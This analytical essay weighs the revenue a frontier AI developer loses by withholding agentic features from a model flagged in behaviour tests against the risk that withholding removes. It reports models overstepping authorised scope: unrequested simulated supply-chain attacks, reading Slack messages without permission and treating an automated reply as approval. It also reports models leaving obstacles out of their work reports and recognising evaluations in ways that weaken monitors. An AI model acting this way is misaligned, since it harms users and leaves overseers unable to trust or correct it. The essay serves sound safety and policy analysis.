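# The commercial cost of withholding agentic features from a frontier model

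## The decision after a model fails a behaviour test

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Developers release new ones every few months, and before each launch they test what the model can do and how it behaves. A new model may be better than the one currently on sale at the work customers pay for, but also take unauthorised actions or give a false account of what it did. If tests show this a few weeks before the launch date, the developer has to decide what to do with the model.

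OpenAI faced this decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before a planned October launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had designed it to work with less human help. Shelving such a model is expensive because the functions that let it overstep its limits also let it do the work customers would buy it for.

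### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do when it has the chance. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may show while completing them, and notes that unsafe propensities can emerge without being taught. Two propensities that matter especially here are scope authorization, OpenAI's term for whether a model stays within what the user has permitted and asks before going further, and honesty about finished work. Below, a flagged model is one whose tests or incidents show a dangerous propensity of this kind.

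Capability scores do not reveal a model's propensities, so developers have to test for those separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues this using an extension of item response theory, a statistical method behind many school exams that estimates the chance of a right answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. The researchers measured four tendencies, including risk aversion and the tendency to talk about subjects one knows nothing about. Models with similar capabilities but different tendencies performed differently, in predictable ways. These traits are mild, and it takes a further step to extend the finding to a model that breaks into computer systems.

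After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test that sets a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The stronger model behaved better in that comparison, but one version later the stronger model behaved worse. A model's capability therefore seems a poor guide, in either direction, to whether it will overstep, though a single test by the seller is weak evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned" despite its result.

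A bad propensity does limited damage in a chatbot, because a person reads the reply before anything happens. Once the model can act, it may complete a step before anyone sees it. The risk also grows with the number of steps. A model that oversteps on one action in a thousand has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in a job of 200 actions, if the actions are independent. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when the company used a long-running model internally, it saw failures its pre-release tests had not captured. The paper explains that persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions.

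Customers want persistent agents, so developers can't just train persistence out of them. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends.

### What a developer can switch off

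Agentic features are the product functions that let a model run code, use a browser or other tools, and work for long periods without approval. A developer can sell the same model with or without each of them.

| Feature | What the customer gets | What an overstepping model could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | The model runs the programs it writes, reads the errors and fixes them | Run commands that nobody asked for, or delete files |
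| Browser and computer use | The model fills in forms, updates customer records and works in ordinary software | Send, buy or submit something under the user's login |
| Outside connections | The model works with the company's email, documents and databases | Reach data or services that the task did not call for |
| Long unattended runs | The customer hands over hours of work and comes back to a result | Take many more steps before a person looks |
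| Teams of agents | Several agents split a large job and work in parallel | Pass mistakes or unapproved instructions to one another |

Computer use is commercially appealing because it lets a model work across whatever software an office already has. Developers normally have to build a dedicated link to connect a model to a program, but Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, points out that a model that can read a screen and operate a mouse doesn't need one. Computer use is slow, however, and GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes a task in OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Few customers would sit and approve every click for that long, so computer use is worth much less without long unattended runs.

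Autonomy also comes in degrees. OpenAI's guidance for developers who use GPT-6.2 Astra, the version it released in November 2026, includes prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and carry on. The prompts also tell it to stop when the scope of the task changes significantly, when it cannot proceed or when the user needs to make a decision, and to check before any destructive act, according to Search Engine Journal. A model with poor scope authorization may not follow these instructions. An approval step that the developer builds into the surrounding software does not depend in the same way on the model following instructions.

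### Four responses

The developer can sell the flagged model with every feature on and rely on monitoring to catch problems.

A developer can narrow the release of a flagged model, leaving the model itself unchanged but offering it with fewer tools, less autonomy or fewer users. OpenAI has restricted both functions and users for other reasons. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came with cyber safeguards that the company said may constrain some customers' security testing. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations. To restrict autonomy, a developer could cap the length of a run or require a person's approval before each outside action.

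Retraining is further training, before or after release, meant to remove the propensity. After GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever led to high scores.

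Withdrawal means not releasing the model, or taking it off sale. Customers stay on the previous model. Some risk may remain, because the company may still use the withdrawn model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own testing and close monitoring.

A company can also take several of these steps one after another. With the long-running model mentioned above, OpenAI paused internal access, improved the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend), added monitoring and user controls, and then restored access to a limited group.

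Narrowing reduces a model's opportunities to take unauthorised actions, while retraining tries to reduce the rate at which it takes them. The expected number of unauthorised acts is roughly the product of the two. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI makes the same distinction between alignment, which makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security measures, which limit what a system can reach.

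A developer can narrow a release quickly and verify the result, since a browser tool is either on or off, but the model's failure rate stays the same and the risk returns with the feature. Retraining, if it works, lets the developer sell every feature, but it is harder to verify. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a better score may partly reflect a model that recognises the test. Removing tools does much more to limit a model that exceeds its permissions than one that misreports its work, because the second can still mislead a user in a plain text reply.

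### How agents earn money

Developers sell agents by subscription and by the token. A token is a unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for a usage allowance. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached subscribers to OpenAI's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans through ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. Heavier use leads people to buy more expensive plans. *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (the-geek.ru) lists two Pro prices, $200 and $500 a month. A mode that generates text up to 4.5 times faster, but uses more of the allowance, is available only for Sol at $200 and for both models at $500.

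Businesses that build products on a model usually pay by the token, through an interface called the API. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and is reading again. Sol costs a quarter as much in each category. These prices come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

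Agents are such good business under this scheme because they process so much text. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An average agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the ratios may have changed since.

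Most of those tokens are input. An agent works in rounds: it reads the record so far, takes an action, adds the result to the record and reads the whole thing again. If it starts with *C* tokens and adds *g* in each of *n* rounds, it reads *nC* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total, so the bill grows with something like the square of the number of rounds. (Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential, which is too strong if each round adds a steady amount.)

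In a plausible hypothetical task, an agent starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 a round for 50 rounds, and writes 500 a round. It reads 2.95 million tokens in total, because it re-reads the earlier text each round, and writes 25,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the task would cost $24.60 without caching, or about $3.00 if all the re-read text is billed at the cached rate. A chat reply that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost just under three cents. The agent task uses about 2,000 times as many tokens as the chat reply and, even with the caching discount, brings in about a hundred times as much revenue.

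Income from agentic features is erratic, and customers do not always get much for their money. In the study, the most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as much in extreme cases. Accuracy tended to peak at intermediate cost. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems they all failed than on the 230 they all solved, and customers who pay by the token are charged for failed attempts too.

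If a developer switches off agentic features, its income from token charges falls immediately. Subscription income falls later and less obviously, as customers decline to upgrade, move to a cheaper plan or leave.

### Who decides, and what they publish

Under OpenAI's published procedure, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group can recommend approving deployment, evaluating the model further or strengthening its protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The final decision therefore rests with executives who are also responsible for revenue.

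OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only partly covers a failed behaviour test. Its thresholds, High and Critical, are levels of capability, and a model can exceed its permissions without reaching either. Leadership therefore seems to have more discretion when a model tends to behave badly than when it has a dangerous capability. These rules may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. Similar frameworks are common at other AI companies and mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

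When a developer launches a model, it normally publishes a system card, a safety report that describes the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and heeds warnings, on whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken, and on outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research. Outsiders tend to learn less about a model that a company holds back. The first public account of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults was a newspaper report that quoted Jain.

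A system card can also show a company selling a model with a known fault. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day the models went on sale. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

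## Estimating the revenue that depends on agentic features

A developer that withholds agentic features usually loses much less than the revenue from its agents, because its previous model stays on sale with its own tools and many customers will keep paying for it. The revenue at stake is therefore the difference between what the developer would earn with the new features on sale and what it would earn without them.

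To estimate the cost of withholding agentic features, the developer starts with the revenue from its own agent products and adds the revenue from agent work that other companies' tools run through its API. It subtracts what those customers would still spend on the predecessor, then adds the future spending it would lose from customers who leave and do not return. Finally, it multiplies the result by its contribution margin, which is the share of extra revenue left after computing and the other costs of serving customers.

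*V* = *m* × [*R* × (*a* + *b*) × (1 − *k*) + *L*]

The term in square brackets is the revenue at stake, and *V* is the restriction's cost to the developer, net of the expenses it saves.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R* | Revenue the developer would expect over the period of the restriction, with the features on sale |
| *a* | Share of *R* from the developer's own agent products |
| *b* | Share of *R* from agents that other firms build and run through the API |
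| *k* | Share of that agent revenue that customers would still spend, on the predecessor or on the new model without its tools |
| *L* | Revenue lost after the restriction ends, from customers who left for good |
| *m* | Contribution margin |

The API share *b* belongs in the sum only if the restriction applies to the API. A developer that removes the browser tool from its own app, but lets other firms connect the same model to a browser, keeps both that revenue and the risk. *L* is counted from the day the features return, because the factor (1 − *k*) already covers losses before then. *L* includes everything else the departing customer used to buy, such as chat subscriptions.

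### Revenue over the period

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best case to use because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results, and the shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

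Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026), which cited the prospectus. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm, puts revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion.

With growth like this, *R* has to be a forecast. Last year's revenue is useless, and even last quarter's is probably too low. *R* should also exclude current revenue that the developer would lose anyway. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms.

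News reports often quote a run rate instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, but the company's actual revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion. Both numbers can be right because Anthropic was much smaller for most of that year. The $80 billion is an outside estimate; Anthropic left its own run-rate figure blank in the October prospectus (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026). A developer that holds features back for six weeks could lose at most six weeks of revenue, or about 12% of its run rate.

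### The developer's own agent products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a customer's code, edits files, runs tests and returns the changes for review. Anthropic released it as a research preview in February 2025 and has since occasionally announced its revenue run rate, which outsiders can use to roughly estimate *a*.

Claude Code's revenue had passed $500 million by September 2025, out of a company total of more than $5 billion, according to Banker.bg's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025). That is about 10%. It passed $1 billion by early December, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025). This is about 11% of the $9 billion that Sacra gives for the whole company at year-end. In February 2026 it exceeded $2.5 billion, roughly 18% of the company total of about $14 billion.

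Analysts were still using the February number long afterwards. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites it when discussing a company run rate of $65 billion, and PitchBook (2026) repeats it in a note written before the prospectus became public. If Claude Code still had an 18% share in the third quarter, it brought in about $3.1 billion. That estimate is a guess from a number more than half a year old, and the real figure may well be higher because the share had been rising.

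PitchBook also puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%. The figure matches an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so gains when Anthropic looks dominant. It measures Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on AI coding, so even if it is right, it can't substitute for *a*, the share of Anthropic's own revenue that comes from agents.

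The prospectus also gives an indication of what individual users spend. In the third quarter, the top 5% of spenders among Claude Enterprise users with Claude Code spent, on average, about 20 times as much as users without it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 高付费客户超 1.19 万家，净收入留存率达 900%* (2026). Users without Claude Code averaged under $75 a month, so the top spenders averaged at most about $1,500. IT之家 describes these as figures per customer, but Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reads the $75 as an amount per user. Rijo must be right, because Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats at $20 each, so no company on it could pay less than $400 a month.

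This comparison sets the heaviest users in one group against the average of the other, so it doesn't show that Claude Code multiplies a customer's spending by 20. The heaviest users are presumably software engineers, who might spend a lot on any AI tool. The typical Claude Code user's spending would be far more useful for estimating *a*.

Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, makes the share harder to estimate. Cowork reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step tasks. Anthropic released it as a preview in January 2026, and wrote in the prospectus that customers adopted it faster than Claude Code at the same stage. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with the ordinary Claude chat app, so a user can now ask a question and assign a long unattended task in the same conversation, and one subscription pays for both. To find *a*, the developer has to work out from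 its usage records which subscribers would cancel or downgrade without the agent.

### Agent work sold through the API

Many customers use a coding assistant or customer service tool from another company instead of Claude Code, and that company pays Anthropic for the tokens. An estimate based only on the developer's own products leaves out this revenue.

According to Sacra, customers who pay by use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. The 79% is not an estimate of *b*, because it includes ordinary API requests with no agent involved. It also includes a good deal of Claude Code revenue, since companies on the self-service Enterprise plan pay API rates for their staff's usage, so adding Claude Code's 18% to the 79% would count some revenue twice.

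In a September 2025 usage report, Anthropic found that about 77% of the tasks businesses sent through its API were fully automated, compared with roughly half on the Claude website, according to Windows Central's *A new Anthropic report shows where AI is spreading fastest*. A task counted as automated if the customer handed over the whole task without going back and forth with the model. This would include a single request to translate a document, which needs no tools and poses little risk of the model overstepping. The 77% figure is therefore too high an estimate of the share of tasks that are agentic.

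Agents' share of revenue can be much larger than their share of tasks, because agent tasks are so much bigger. The hypothetical coding task in the previous section brought in about a hundred times as much revenue as a chat reply. At that ratio, agents account for about half of revenue if one job in a hundred is an agent task, and 84% if five in a hundred are. So *b* could be large even if most API customers do nothing agentic, and counts of tasks or users will tend to understate it badly.

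One product on the API, Claude Managed Agents, is agentic by design. It runs long tasks on Anthropic's own systems, and Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour a session is active, in addition to the charge for tokens. This billing gives Anthropic an exact record of some agent use. Other firms' agents run on those firms' own computers, so Anthropic would have to infer that use from patterns in the requests, such as long sequences of repeated tool calls.

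### What customers would still spend on the predecessor

Customers can keep running agents on the old model, so the developer loses only the extra revenue that agentic features on the new model would have brought in. This makes *k* one of the most important terms in the formula. It is also very hard to estimate, because nobody can observe what customers would have spent if a launch had gone differently.

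One launch gives a rough idea of the upper end. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and its prospectus lists the model among the reasons quarterly growth rose from 48% at the end of that year to 132% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). Revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about $2.0 billion. Another 48% increase would have brought it to $3.0 billion, but it reached $4.7 billion. The $1.7 billion difference is 36% of first-quarter revenue. Only part of this is due to Opus 4.5, since Cowork came out in the same quarter. But growth might have fallen below 48% without a new model, in which case Opus 4.5 added more than this calculation suggests.

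The third quarter of 2026 suggests a higher *k*. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, called it a rough patch for Anthropic, in which people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, or 47%, so customers evidently kept buying despite their low opinion of the newest models. Growth did slow sharply, but there are possible explanations other than the models' poor reception. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation, and if so, a new model would add less revenue than Opus 4.5 did.

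Withholding a cheaper model can even raise a developer's revenue for a while. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so the developer earns less from the new model unless customers give it at least 67% more work. Cheaper models tend to attract more work, but this takes time. Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A developer that delays a cheaper model by a few weeks may therefore lose almost no revenue at first, but it would lose revenue later as customers compared its prices with those of its rivals.

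### Customers who do not come back

Large customers can move quickly. Sacra observes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. This hurts a developer that holds a model back, but customers who move this easily can also return once the features are available. Most of this movement therefore belongs in *k*, with *L* covering only lasting changes of supplier.

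Customers sometimes make lasting changes to which models they use. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Once a company has its own model, it has little reason to go back to paying for someone else's. Some customers are looking to switch because of cost alone. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the head of the technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". None of these cases began with a developer withholding features, so they show that customers can leave but are weak evidence of how many would.

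Some large customers have contracts that commit them to spend a minimum amount over one or more years, but the others can use Claude less. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

*L* also depends heavily on a few buyers. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months, including more than 1,900 who brought in at least $1 million and around 250 who brought in at least $10 million. These customers supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest accounted for about 36% of revenue in the first quarter and 21% in the third. Their share fell because revenue from other customers grew faster, though revenue from all five reached a record.

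An average top-five customer therefore brought in about $700 million in the third quarter. Losing one for a year would cost Anthropic $2.8 billion in revenue, more than losing a thousand average customers from the $100,000 group. A percentage based on past departures can't capture that risk, so the developer would do better to ask its largest customers what they would do if it withheld agentic features.

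The prospectus also reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This is what a fixed group of customers spends now, divided by what the same group spent a year earlier, including customers who cut back or stopped. A group that spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and nine times that is $12.4 billion. If the measure covers all customers, those from a year earlier supplied nearly 75% of the latest quarter's revenue.

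For *L*, this means that when a customer leaves, Anthropic loses that customer's future growth in spending as well as its present spending. But projecting the 900% forward would be a mistake, because a customer who spends $1 million and multiplies that by nine every year would be spending $729 million after three years. The figure also comes from a year in which Anthropic kept adding agentic features, so it does not measure how loyal customers would be if the company removed some.

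### What is left after costs

A developer that loses a sale also avoids the cost of serving that customer. Anthropic's largest expense is computing and infrastructure, which came to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, and rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter. This spending covers training new models and the company's own use of Claude as well as serving customers, so the remaining 45% or 42% is not the contribution margin. Sacra warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

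Anthropic also pays fees to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for reselling Claude. These fees made up most of the $3.17 billion that Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year. They grew by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, so they must have totaled between $2.7 billion and $3.17 billion, or 17 to 19% of revenue.

This gives a rough range for *m*. About 25% of revenue would be left after computing and cloud fees if all computing spending went on serving customers, and about 83% if serving them cost nothing extra. The actual figure for an ordinary sale is between the two, and the developer knows it from its own records.

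The cloud fees also affect comparisons between companies. Anthropic counts the full price that a customer pays through a cloud company as revenue, while some rivals count only what they keep, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). If the cloud company keeps $20 of a $100 sale, the first method records $100 and the second $80, though both developers receive $80. Comparing lost revenue alone will therefore make the first developer's loss look larger. Multiplying each company's lost revenue by its own contribution margin removes the difference.

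The loss depends even more on what happens to the freed computing capacity. Suppose that $100 of agent revenue requires $40 of computing and $17 of cloud fees. If the developer can stop paying for the computing, losing the sale costs it $43. If it has already committed to pay for the capacity, as Anthropic largely has, and the capacity sits idle, the loss is $83. If other customers are waiting and will pay $80 for the same capacity, the developer recovers about $66 after fees and loses only about $17.

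Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the third quarter and attributed the fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs more than capacity booked in advance. A company in that position could sell the capacity that a restriction frees, use it internally, or rent less short-term computing. Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. List prices probably exaggerate what that work is worth, since employees do not pay them. A restriction also frees less capacity than it seems to, because many affected customers will run their agents on the model's predecessor.

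### OpenAI and Codex

OpenAI has postponed its own listing to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), so it has no public prospectus to supply the formula's inputs. The available data cover how people use its products, which is a poor substitute for revenue data.

In September 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude's use and less than 8% of ChatGPT's, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025). ChatGPT was used far more for looking things up. This suggests that coding agents brought in a smaller share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's at the time, though a small group of programmers can bring in a lot of revenue. The figures are also more than a year old, and OpenAI has since put much more effort into Codex and added ChatGPT Work for office tasks. ChatGPT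 had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, and agentic features may matter very little to most of them.

Subscriptions are the main difficulty, because what a subscriber pays for agentic features can exceed what OpenAI would lose by withholding them. A person who pays OpenAI $500 a month for the larger Pro plan may use it almost entirely for Codex, so in a sense the whole $500 is agent revenue. But if OpenAI releases the new model without agentic features, it loses $300 a month if that person moves down to the $200 plan, and nothing if they stay because the older model still works in Codex. OpenAI could estimate these losses from past upgrades and cancellations. An outsider would need the number of subscribers on each plan and their reasons for paying.

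### A range for Anthropic

The formula gives a very wide range for Anthropic. The table covers a case in which the company withholds a new model's agentic features for one quarter, both in its own products and through the API, with third-quarter revenue as *R*.

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | $17.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| *a* + *b* | 18% | 50% | 79% |
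| 1 − *k* | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| *L* | None | $0.7 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Revenue at stake | $0.3 billion | $2.8 billion | $8.9 billion |
| *m* | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| Cost to the developer, *V* | $0.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $7.4 billion |

The low figure for *a* + *b* is Claude Code's February share with nothing added for the API, and the high figure counts every customer who pays by use as an agent customer. The high value of 1 − *k* gives a loss within the quarter of about 36% of revenue, as in the Opus 4.5 calculation, and the low and middle values are guesses. The middle value of *L* corresponds to losing one average top-five customer for a further quarter, and the high value to losing the same customer for a year. The values in the middle column are judgements about what seems reasonable, not measurements.

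Common mistakes in this estimate are large enough to change a decision. In the middle column, treating all agent revenue as lost would put the revenue at stake at $9.2 billion, more than three times the correct figure. Counting only Claude Code and omitting the API would give $1.5 billion, about half the correct figure. Entering Sacra's $80 billion run rate as the quarter's revenue would give $10.7 billion. If Anthropic could sell all the freed capacity to other customers at the same price, the loss within the quarter would almost disappear, leaving only the loss from customers who never came back.

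*R* can be estimated reasonably well from public figures, but they do little more than limit the range of the other quantities. They do not include Claude Code's current revenue, the agentic share of API sales, the cost of serving an agent, or what customers would spend on a predecessor. A developer can look up most of this internally, but *k* and *L* remain uncertain even with full access to the accounts. The developer could learn something about *k* by giving a new model to randomly chosen customers a few weeks before the others and comparing the two groups' total spending. It couldn't do this with a model already under suspicion, so it would have to run the comparison on earlier, safer launches and hope that customers respond similarly to this one.

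## Estimating how much risk withholding them removes

The expected harm from selling a flagged model with its agentic features is the number of agent runs, times the rate of serious unauthorised acts per run, times the average harm per act.

*E* = *N* × *p* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of jobs customers give the model's agents over the period, *p* is the number of serious unauthorised acts per job, and *H* is the average harm per act, in money if the developer wants to compare it with lost revenue. As before, narrowing lowers the opportunities, *N*, and retraining lowers the rate, *p*. Narrowing also lowers *H*, because an agent with fewer tools does less damage when it oversteps. (A limit on run length can lower *p* a little too, but the model's tendency at each step stays the same.)

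A developer can forecast *N* from its usage records. The other two terms, *p* and *H*, are much harder to estimate, and their errors multiply. If each could be ten times too high or too low, *E* could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

### The rate of serious acts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated GPT-6 Astra before its release. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a simulated supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use) without being asked. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests.

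AISI set up conditions likely to provoke this behaviour. The models faced a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off the classifiers, filters that block dangerous cyber activity in the version on sale. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

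The result also depended heavily on the instructions. In an earlier count, which OpenAI published in Astra's system card, the model behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the same model did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

The 29.2% and 6.3% figures are the chances of an attack given a hard hacking task, an apparent gap in the rules and no filters. Few customers create that combination, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. If one customer job in 10,000 resembled the test, Astra's 29.2% would add about 0.003 percentage points to *p*. The test also covers only one type of misconduct, so it doesn't measure how often the model would delete a customer's files or send an email it shouldn't.

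OpenAI has published figures that are closer to ordinary use. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending with simulated tools. A monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it used a service's credentials to read Slack messages without permission. The monitor flagged Astra at severity 3 or above 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%).

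Astra's rate on AISI's test is more than 450 times its rate in this simulation. The ranking of the two models also changes from test to test.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated hacking exercise | Completing a supply-chain attack that nobody requested | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's very hard hacking tasks, at maximum reasoning effort | Attacking a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
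| OpenAI's test of respect for warnings, at maximum reasoning effort | Looking for a way around a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI's simulated office work, with rules on when to ask | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's simulated internal coding | Receiving a flag at severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better on all four of OpenAI's tests but worse on AISI's. OpenAI built its second test after the Hugging Face breach and did not train Astra on copies of it, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised acts in other tasks. That training may have taught Astra to respect limits in general, or only in situations like those it had practised. AISI's result is a reason to suspect that Astra respects limits only in familiar situations, though the test's artificial conditions leave room for doubt.

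The internal coding simulation is the best of these for estimating *p*, but it has several weaknesses. It covers OpenAI's employees, whose work differs from that of customers. It also regenerates only one turn of each conversation. If a job has 20 turns, each with a 0.063% chance of a serious act, the chance of at least one is a little over 1%. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning to judge its intentions, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more cases.

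Small counts add further uncertainty. With 34 flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.09%, even if the simulation were perfect. Neither model received a severity 4 flag, which is for acts that form part of a broader misaligned plan. But zero in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 18,000, or about 55 such acts in a million jobs.

### Models that recognise a test

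Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes measured rates unreliable if it changes the model's behaviour. In the internal coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In separate tests by Apollo Research, Astra's reasoning showed it in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6.2 Astra again showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so the problem seems to be growing.

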